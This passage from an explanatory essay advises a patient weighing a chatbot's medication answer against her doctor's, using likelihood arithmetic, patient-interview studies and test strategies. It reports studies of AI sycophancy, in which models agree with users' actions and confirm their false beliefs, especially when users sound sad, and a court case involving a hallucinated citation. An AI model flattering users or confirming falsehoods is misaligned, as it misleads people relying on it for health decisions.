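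As before, she should ask an open question, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. That study was about personal conduct, where there is often no fact to check. Oxford researchers tested factual questions on five models they had trained to sound warmer. According to The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*, the warmer versions were more likely to confirm a user's stated false belief, especially when the user also mentioned feeling sad. The five models were fairly old, and most chatbots haven't had this training.

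Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" used to be a poor test, because models often gave up right answers when challenged. Queen and Zou found that models have largely stopped doing this. If so, a chatbot backing down is now better evidence that its first answer was wrong, though one that keeps its answer may still be repeating a mistake.

### Testing a source on a familiar subject

Suppose the patient is a bookkeeper. She could ask the chatbot ten questions about sales tax, mark the answers herself, and use the result to decide how much to trust its medical answers.

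The novelist Michael Crichton described a mistake people make with this kind of evidence. A reader sees that a newspaper article on a subject she knows well has badly misunderstood it. She then turns the page and reads about another country's politics as if the rest of the paper were accurate. Crichton called this "Gell-Mann amnesia" in a 2002 speech, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it.

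The reader can reasonably read on, because a different journalist probably wrote the next article, and a paper that is bad at physics may be excellent on football. But she has learned that the paper's editors let a confident error through, and that is relevant to every page. Similarly, if the chatbot confidently gets a tax rule wrong, the patient should remember when she asks about her tablets that it can sound confident when it is wrong.

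Success in one subject is harder to generalize to another. A chatbot that was right 92% of the time would answer all ten tax questions correctly with probability 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. One that was right 75% of the time would do so with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Ten right answers would therefore be strong evidence for the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 8, but only on tax questions like those she asked. The chatbot's training text may cover common tax rules thoroughly but contain very little about her combination of medicines.

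The test has another problem. A bookkeeper will include the facts that matter in a tax question, but she doesn't know which facts matter in a question about blood thinners. So her test measures how well the chatbot answers an expert's questions, when she needs to know how well it answers a novice's.

She would learn more from questions close to the one she can't answer. She could ask what to do about a missed dose and compare the reply with the leaflet in her packet. She should test the model she plans to rely on, because results from one model may not hold for another. When Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models, 22 of the findings had largely disappeared.

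### Putting one source's reason to the other

The doctor and the chatbot may not have answered the same question. The doctor may want her to stop because her last blood test showed that her kidneys clear the drug slowly, a fact the chatbot never had. Its answer could be right for most patients but wrong for her. The calculations at the start of this section assume that both sources had the same facts.

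She can find out by asking each source for its main reason and passing that reason to the other. She can also ask the chatbot which facts would reverse its answer. If it mentions kidneys, she has a specific fact to check with the surgery. If both sources keep their answers after hearing the same facts, the disagreement is real. But this exchange is much looser than the debates that made lay people more accurate in the 2025 and 2026 experiments, where each AI system had instructions to defend one side. Like those debates, it won't expose a mistake that both sides make.

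### Taking the chatbot's answer to the doctor

Patients already take AI answers to their doctors. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had asked an AI system about their health. Many had hidden that their questions came partly from AI because they feared the doctor would feel distrusted. Those who told their doctors generally reported good reactions, including fuller explanations, but they may have had friendlier doctors. The sample was also young, with two-thirds aged 18 to 25.

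A patient had severe toothache late at night from gum disease. An AI system suggested that rinsing the infected area might help. The dentist recommended an extraction the next day, but agreed to try rinsing first when the patient asked. This doesn't show that the dentist's first recommendation was wrong. The patient was afraid of extractions, and learning of an alternative made it possible to say so.

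Another interviewee had a spreading pain that the AI system suggested could be shingles. There was no rash, so the first doctor recommended a breast examination, which found nothing. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the interviewee lost some trust in the first doctor. That may have been unfair. An examination has little downside and a missed breast disease could be very serious, so the first doctor could have been right to recommend one even if they thought shingles more likely.

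Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people who had both consulted an AI system and seen a health professional in the previous six months. Those who rated the AI's explanations more highly tended to trust doctors more. The study relied on people's own reports, and nobody checked whether the AI or the doctors were right, so it can't show that taking an AI's answer to a doctor leads to better decisions.

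By this arithmetic, a third opinion could help a great deal. Suppose the patient rings a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the other two. The pharmacist's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%). If the pharmacist agrees with the chatbot, the chatbot's chance of being right rises from 67% to about 95%. If the pharmacist agrees with the doctor, it falls to about 18%. The patient should follow the pharmacist in both cases, which raises her chance of getting the right answer from 67% to 90%.

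That depends on the pharmacist using her own knowledge or looking up the guidance, and some experts now ask chatbots too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an American appeals court took a case away from a federal judge whose clerk had used an AI tool and whose order cited a decision that didn't exist. If the pharmacist typed the question into the same chatbot and read out the reply, her agreement would leave the chatbot's chance of being right at 67%. The patient should ask her where she got her answer.
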